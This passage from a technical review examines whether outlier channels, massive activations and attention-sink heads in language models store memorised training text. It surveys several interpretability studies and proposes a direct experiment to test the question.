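Some nullspace latents act through the shared divisor in normalisation. They lengthen the final vector in a direction that the output matrix ignores, which increases the divisor and shrinks all the scores. If the only two candidate words score 3 and 0, the first has a probability of 95%. Halving the scores lowers that to 82% without changing which word is more likely. When the researchers removed one such pair, the model became more confident, and most of the effect disappeared if they held the divisor fixed. Qiu attributes a similar rescaling role to outlier channels.

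This study is only indirect evidence about outlier channels, because the researchers did not check whether dense latents align with them, and a direction can be active on most tokens without being large in any one channel. None of the six types corresponds to word frequency, and more than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. The study does show that a signal present at nearly every token can have a useful function, such as tracking position or adjusting confidence.

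### Word frequencies and stored text

Word frequencies come from the training text, so a model that has learned them has stored something about its data. What it has stored is a statistic over all the texts together:

f(w) = number of times w occurs / total number of words

The outlier channels and the output matrix are well suited to holding such a table. If each word's score is the log of its frequency, log f(w), softmax returns exactly f(w), because exp(log f(w)) = f(w) and the frequencies sum to 1. In the example above, the outlier channels gave "the" an advantage of 4 over "States", which corresponds to "the" being e⁴, or about 55, times as common.

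The table doesn't record word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give identical counts, so it's impossible to tell from the counts which sentence a model read. The table is also tiny compared with the training text. Pythia-12B trained on about 300 billion tokens and has 50,688 vocabulary entries, or one frequency for every 6 million tokens. Adding a passage that contains "the" three times would change the frequency of "the" by about one part in 5 billion.

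A very rare word is a partial exception. If a name occurs in only one document, a frequency above zero shows that the model trained on that document. But the frequency doesn't give the words around the name, which the model would need to reproduce the passage.

Training a model on a corpus with all its words shuffled would separate word-frequency information from memorised text, because shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but removes the original passages. If last-layer outlier channels still formed and still favoured common words, that would show that a model can produce them without storing passages.

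## Do outlier channels or high-gain heads store memorised text?

There is no good evidence that outlier channels or high-gain heads store memorised text. Massive activations are almost the same in every text, so they can't hold the words of a particular passage. Some attention heads help a model reproduce its training text, but they may only find or pass on what other weights store, and it is unclear whether any of them are sink heads. Outlier channels vary enough to carry information about a passage, but the main studies of memorisation have examined heads and layers, not channels.

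### Reciting, recalling and guessing

A model can reproduce something from its training text in several ways:

- **Verbatim memorisation** means reproducing a stretch of training text word for word when given its beginning. The usual test gives the model the first 32 or 50 tokens of a passage, takes the most likely token at every step, and checks whether the next 32 or 50 tokens match the original exactly.
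- **Factual recall** requires the content but not the wording. A model can name the capital of the United States without being able to recite any sentence about it.
- **Guessing** produces an exact match because the beginning of the passage largely determines the rest, as in a list of consecutive numbers or computer code that repeats a pattern.

General language ability contributes to all three. In a recited passage, the model may be able to predict most of the tokens from grammar and common phrases, so it needs stored text for only a few. Damage to its general ability will therefore stop recitation too.

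Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, and errors are independent, it completes 50 tokens without a mistake 61% of the time. At 95% per token, this falls to 8%. Such a small loss of per-token accuracy might barely change a multiple-choice test score.

### What each version of the hypothesis predicts

A model computes its activations afresh for each text and keeps only its weights from one text to the next, so an activation can't itself store a passage. Outliers could still be involved in memorisation in other ways, which lead to different predictions. In the table, "ordinary text" means text that the model hasn't memorised but predicts as well as memorised text.

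| Hypothesis | Prediction |
|---|---|
| An outlier channel or massive activation carries information about a memorised passage | Its values differ between passages, and replacing them with their average harms recitation more than prediction of ordinary text |
| A high-gain head looks up memorised text | Removing the head harms recitation more than prediction of ordinary text |
| Memorising text produces outliers | Models that memorise more have more or larger outliers |
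| Outliers serve general computation | Removing them harms recitation and prediction of ordinary text about equally |

### A head that attends to rare words

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known candidate for a memorisation head. The study used GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public collection of text and code. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of 13,450 passages. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages, and for 12,422 it made a mistake within the first 11 tokens.

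Stoehr and colleagues then looked for weights that would make the memorised passages less likely without changing the model's predictions for other passages. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (counting from zero) stood out. This head attends more to rare tokens. Summing its attention over 1,000 passages, they found a correlation of −0.97 between how common a token was, relative to the others in its passage, and how much attention it received.

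Distinctive words also matter for recitation. In one passage, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, made the model's output match 45 fewer tokens of the original text. The researchers suggest that the head may collect a passage's rare words into a signature, which the model uses to look up the rest. If so, the head helps the model find the stored text but doesn't store it.

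They also tested whether changing a few weights could make the model forget. They trained it for ten steps to stop reciting the memorised passages while keeping its original continuations of the others. All passages started with 50 matching tokens:

| Weights trained | Matching tokens, memorised passages | Matching tokens, other passages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.9 | 45.1 |
| The 0.1% with the largest gradients | 26.8 | 45.8 |
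| A random 0.1% | 49.8 | 44.9 |

Changing a small set of weights is therefore enough to disrupt recitation. But these weights are not all in the one head, and disrupting recitation by changing a weight doesn't show that the weight stores the text.

The evidence about the head itself is weaker because it comes from gradients and attention patterns, not from removing the head. The preference for rare words also isn't specific to memorised text, because the model must have been unable to fully recite at least 558 of the 1,000 passages. The researchers also copied activations between runs on original and altered passages, which is a more direct way to find causes, and the results pointed to other components.

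### Switching off attention one layer at a time

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, came closer to a causal test. They used two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, and about 15,000 passages per family. Each model could recite more than 90% of its family's passages. In one layer at a time, they made every token attend only to itself, so that the layer could not move information between tokens. They chose this method because setting the attention output to zero made the models produce gibberish.

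The effect depended on the layer. In the early layers, the change reduced benchmark scores to the level of guessing and almost eliminated recitation. In the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers, it greatly reduced recitation but had little effect on benchmark scores or on perplexity on Wikipedia text. The Pythia models showed the same pattern, although recitation fell less in the larger ones.

Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the later layers is mainly responsible for memorisation. Unlike most studies, theirs compares memorisation with ordinary prediction, but the measures aren't equally sensitive. One wrong token ends an exact match and can change the rest of the output, while a small change in probabilities barely affects perplexity or a multiple-choice answer.

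The intervention can also amplify sink heads that it was meant to switch off. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to a sink with a value vector near zero, and 5% to the current token, whose value vector has a length of 1. The head's normal output has a length of about 0.05. When the intervention makes the token attend only to itself, the length rises to 1. This twentyfold increase adds noise that could be enough to break an exact recitation.

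### Circuits that start and continue a recitation

*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) looked for the connections a model uses to recite memorised text. The study also used GPT-Neo 125M and found 4,047 Wikipedia passages it could recite perfectly. For each passage, the researchers shortened the prompt until the model stopped reproducing the original, to find the point where recitation begins.

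They then ran the model on pairs of similar texts and copied activations from one run into the other along selected connections between components. Copying along 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, reproduced 95% of the effect on whether a recitation starts. Copying along 14 connections reproduced at least 98% of the effect on continuing a recitation.

The 141 connections for starting a recitation also controlled its continuation. Changing them cut the share of cases in which the model preferred the memorised token from 97% to about 13%. The connections for continuing a recitation had less control over its start. Lasy and colleagues propose that a small trigger mechanism controls when the model uses memorised text, while the text itself is spread more widely through the model.

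The 14-connection result may have little to do with memory. The texts in each pair differ only in their last token. In one pair, the model predicts "hockey" after "Pakistani field" and "who" after "Pakistani politician". Any connections that carry the last token forward would switch the model between these predictions, whether or not it had memorised the passage.

The researchers could also use the same 14 connections to stop recitation in other kinds of text, cutting the preference for the memorised token from 78% to 10% in code and from 90% to 4% in web pages. They were much less successful at using them to cause recitation there. When they set activations to zero or to their averages instead of copying them from a matched text, the circuits no longer worked. The circuits are therefore enough to distinguish between particular pairs of texts, but not to produce recitation on their own.

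### Guessed passages and recalled passages

Studies that count every exact match as memorised can mix different processes. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether these processes look different in a model's attention. They treated each layer's attention weights for a 64-token passage as an image, then trained small convolutional networks, which are designed to recognise visual patterns, to sort the passages by kind of memorisation. The passages came from Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters.

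They started with an earlier scheme by Prashanth and colleagues, which sorts memorised passages into those with many copies in the training data, those that follow a simple template, and the rest. The last group seems to show few-shot memorisation, in which a model memorises text from only a few copies. The networks often confused this group with the other two.

A simpler scheme with three classes worked much better. One class is passages the model hasn't memorised. Memorised passages are split into guesses, where the prompt largely determines the continuation, and recall, which covers all the others.

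| Scheme | Classes | Lowest F1 score of any class | Rescaled so that chance is 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prashanth and colleagues | 4 | 64.7% | 53% |
| Guess, recall, not memorised | 3 | 89.0% | 84% |

The F1 score combines the share of a class's members that the network identifies with how often it is right when it predicts that class. The last column accounts for three classes being easier to guess than four.

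Dentan and colleagues conclude that few-shot verbatim memorisation has no attention mechanism of its own. Many apparent cases may be templates or passages with near-copies elsewhere in the data. The networks took only attention weights as input, however, so few-shot memorisation could still look different in the value vectors or feed-forward blocks.

Guessing and recall also depend on different layers. For guesses, the most informative attention was in the lower layers, peaking at layer 6 in the 12B model, and often linked repeated parts of a passage. For recall, it was in the highest layers and linked each token to the few before it. Attention in the middle layers was the most informative for text the model hadn't memorised.

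This division could reconcile the earlier results. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' data were code, so the rare-word head in an early layer may mainly help the model guess. Menta and colleagues disrupted recall more selectively in the late layers, where the short-range links are. But the layer findings are based on what the networks used to classify passages, not on removing attention, and they cover only Pythia.

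### Important heads in six model families

Most of this work uses GPT-Neo or Pythia because their training data are public. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, March 2026) extended it to 20 models of up to 32 billion parameters from six families. The share of passages that models could recite varied up to 100-fold between families. StarCoder, a code model, had the highest share, at nearly 10%.

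The models also differ in the kind of text they memorise. Code and other highly structured text made up 74% of the memorised passages in Pythia-12B but only 44% in OLMo3-32B. We may therefore learn more from studies of Pythia about guessing than about the recall of ordinary prose.

To find important heads, Chen and colleagues replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how much the recited text changed. They then compared the top 20% of heads for different passages and different domains, such as code or web pages. Overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 11%.

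| Model | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Heads in the top 20% for every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 67.6% | 15.0% | 0% |
| OpenLLaMA-13B | 83.9% | 17.7% | 0.44% |
| OLMo2-13B | 87.7% | 18.9% | 0.38% |
| OLMo3-32B | 96.6% | 22.5% | 1.37% |
| StarCoder-7B | 96.8% | 13.6% | 0% |

Passages from the same domain depend on largely the same heads, but different domains share only slightly more heads than chance would predict. In most of the models, a few heads matter in every domain, and Chen and colleagues suggest these heads may serve memorisation itself. Pythia-12B and the two larger StarCoder models have no such heads.

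Models in the same family had important heads in similar layers, but the pattern differed between families. In Pythia-12B, the heads shared across domains were mostly in the early and middle layers, while OLMo2-13B also had some in later layers. A universal memorisation head in a fixed part of the network therefore seems unlikely.

The head rankings come from memorised passages alone, so they can't separate memorisation from general language ability. A head that matters for all text would also rank highly in every domain. Running the same test on ordinary text would show whether any of these heads matter more for recitation.

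### Are any of these heads sink heads?

These studies ranked heads by their gradients, attention patterns or effects on recitation, not by how much they attend to the first token. The available clues are mixed.

The rare-word head in GPT-Neo is probably not a strong sink head. In the example that Stoehr and colleagues plot, no head in that layer gives any token as much as a fifth of its attention. Gu and colleagues found that sinks are usually weaker in early layers. The correlation of −0.97 doesn't show whether the head is a sink, because a sink at the first token would add attention to common and rare words alike if passages begin with both, and adding the same amount to every word leaves a correlation unchanged.

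The late-layer heads that Dentan and colleagues link to recall are better candidates. They attend to the few preceding tokens, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that sink heads tend to give their remaining attention to nearby tokens, so the same head could act as a sink and contribute to recall. But the method of Dentan and colleagues is designed to discount patterns that occur in every class, so it would miss a sink that is equally strong in memorised and ordinary text.

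Chen and colleagues' method could even make sink heads look important when they contribute almost nothing, because replacing a near-zero output with the average of the other heads adds a signal. Measuring the average attention to the first token in each of the highest-ranked heads would show how often this happens.

Yona and colleagues also report a link between failures of the first-token circuit and leaked training text, but such a failure could trigger a leak even if the text is stored elsewhere in the model.

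### Overfitting without sinks

If memorising text produced attention sinks, a model that saw the same text hundreds of times should have many. Gu and colleagues' runs with different amounts of distinct text show the opposite. Each of these small models processed about 20 billion tokens in total:

| Distinct text | Passes through the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens | 4 | Sinks in 18% of heads |
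| 100 million tokens | 200 | Early overfitting, sinks in less than 1% of heads |
| 50 million tokens | 400 | Early overfitting, sinks in less than 1% of heads |

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training text but gets worse on new text. The two models trained on little data began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, around the time sinks appeared in the model trained on 5 billion tokens. Sinks therefore depend on having enough varied text, and overfitting neither requires nor produces them.

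This is good evidence that memorisation doesn't cause sinks, though the researchers measured loss rather than recitation. Models that have seen a text 200 or 400 times can probably recite much of it, but we don't know how much. The experiment also didn't include outlier channels, which may form for other reasons.

In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, they replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, so that it carried no information about what followed. Sinks still formed at that token, and the share of heads with sinks rose from 18% to 27%.

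### Why a massive activation can't hold a passage

The first token can attend only to itself, so its massive activation can't depend on any later word. If every text starts with the same beginning-of-sequence marker, the activation is the same for all of them.

Massive activations at full stops and line breaks vary little, though they could in principle depend on the text before them. Sun and colleagues found that the largest one in LLaMA2-7B stays close to 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. At that size, bf16 can represent only multiples of 16. If the values follow a bell curve, each carries about 5 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 36 equally likely cases. Identifying one token from LLaMA2's 32,000-token vocabulary takes about 15 bits. A second massive activation at the same token adds little information, because the ratio between the two is nearly constant.

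Replacing massive activations with their averages also barely changed LLaMA2-7B's perplexity, which rose from 7.85 to 7.86. That fits the argument but is weaker evidence about recitation, because memorised passages may be too rare to affect the average much. If they made up 1% of the tokens and accounted for the entire increase, the probability of a memorised token would fall from 95% to about 84%, and the token would still be the model's first choice. If they made up only 0.1%, the probability would fall to about 27%, and recitation might stop.

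This argument doesn't apply to outlier channels, because they have a value at every token and those values vary. A prompt of 50 tokens gives 50 values per channel in each layer. If each value carried 2 bits, together they would carry 100 bits, more than the 40 needed to label a trillion passages. In an outlier channel, only the variation around the constant part could identify a passage.

Even a channel that tracks only word frequency could help a model recall memorised text, because the frequencies of 50 successive words could identify a passage. Such a channel could also help direct the rare-word head's attention. This possible connection is speculative, because the link between outlier channels and the frequency of the word being read was found in BERT, and the rare-word head was found in GPT-Neo.

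### Using the prompt and recalling facts

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, tested another kind of outlier, which affects how well a model uses its prompt. These "massive values" are unusually large entries in the query and key vectors of individual heads, not in the residual stream. An entry counts as massive if its overall size across all tokens is more than five times the average for that head.

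These large entries occur at similar places in different heads, and the value vectors don't have them. Jin and colleagues attribute them to rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key entries by an angle that depends on the token's position. GPT-2 and OPT, which don't use this encoding, don't show the pattern.

The researchers replaced the largest entries with an average value while the model read the prompt, then let it generate its answer normally. The first three tasks below mainly require using the prompt, and the last two require stored facts:

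| Task | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 81.3% → 15.1% | 76.9% → 4.0% | 86.6% → 16.1% |
| Finding a short passkey in filler text | 100% → 2% | 100% → 9% | 100% → 9% |
| Judging film reviews | 94.7% → 1.8% | 95.4% → 11.0% | 96.8% → 6.5% |
| Facts about cities | 99.7% → 76.4% | 99.4% → 88.2% | 97.7% → 81.5% |
| Facts about sports, art, technology and celebrities, average | 87.1% → 73.9% | 94.0% → 71.6% | 93.6% → 71.4% |

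Altering other entries changed the scores very little. The large query and key entries therefore matter far more for using the prompt than for recalling facts, the opposite of what one would expect if they mainly helped recall stored knowledge.

However, the paper understates the effect on facts by calling it subtle. Scores on individual fact tests fell by 9 to 30 points. On the yes-or-no questions about cities, where guessing would score about 50%, Gemma's lead over guessing fell by almost half.

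Some of the damage to prompt use may be broken output. Judging whether a film review is positive also has two possible answers, so a model that misunderstood the reviews would still be right about half the time, far more often than the 2% observed. In Llama3-8B, perplexity on this task rose to about 80 and the output became very repetitive, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Mathematics problems also need longer answers than fact questions, so errors have more chances to accumulate.

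Recitation needs both of these abilities, because a model has to recognise the prompt and then supply text from its weights. Altering the large query and key entries would probably stop recitation, but that might be because the model could no longer read the prompt. The experiment also doesn't show what outlier channels do, since each head computes its queries and keys from a mixture of all the channels.

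### Similar names for different things

Several terms make the link between outliers and memorisation sound more established than it is. "Memorization sinks" are neurons that researchers reserve for memorised text when they design a model's training. They are unrelated to attention sinks, which ordinary models develop without being designed to. "Outlier heuristics", a term from 2025, refers to small shifts in the activity of ordinary neurons that let a model fit exceptional examples, and these shifts involve no extreme values. Jin and colleagues' "massive values" are distinct from massive activations.

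### The missing direct test

A direct test would alter the outlier channels and compare the effect on recitation with the effect on ordinary prediction. None of these memorisation studies did this. Menta and colleagues came closest, but they changed whole attention layers. The studies that removed outlier channels didn't measure recitation separately.

The choice of comparison text would be crucial. A model is already very confident about a memorised passage, so its loss there has more room to rise than on text it finds difficult. Guessable passages would be a better control, because the model can predict them just as confidently without having stored them. The key quantity is:

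D = (increase in loss on recalled passages) − (increase in loss on guessable passages)

The two sets of passages should start with the same loss. If altering the outlier channels raised the loss by 0.5 on both, D would be 0, and the channels would probably help with prediction in general. If the loss rose by 1.5 on recalled passages and 0.5 on guessable ones, D would be 1, which would suggest that the channels have a specific role in memorisation.

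The result would be easier to interpret if each channel were set to its average rather than to zero. This would remove the variation that could identify a passage but keep the large constant that the rest of the model depends on. It would also help to give the model the correct text at every step, rather than its own output, so that one error doesn't affect all the later tokens. The control channels should account for as much of the activations' variance as the outlier channels do, which random channels would not.

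Pythia-12B would be a suitable model because its training text is public, researchers have already collected passages it can recite, and Macocco and colleagues have identified 36 outlier channels in its last layer. Channels in the middle layers would need a separate test, since most of those 36 channels are not outliers there.

Comparing models trained with and without outliers would test whether memorisation needs them, without damaging a finished model. Gu and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, in which the attention weights don't have to sum to 1. The sigmoid model had no massive activations and almost no sinks, and its loss was 3.10, compared with 3.07 for the softmax model. If the sigmoid model could recite as many passages from its training text as the softmax model, a model of that size would not need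 massive activations or sinks to memorise text.
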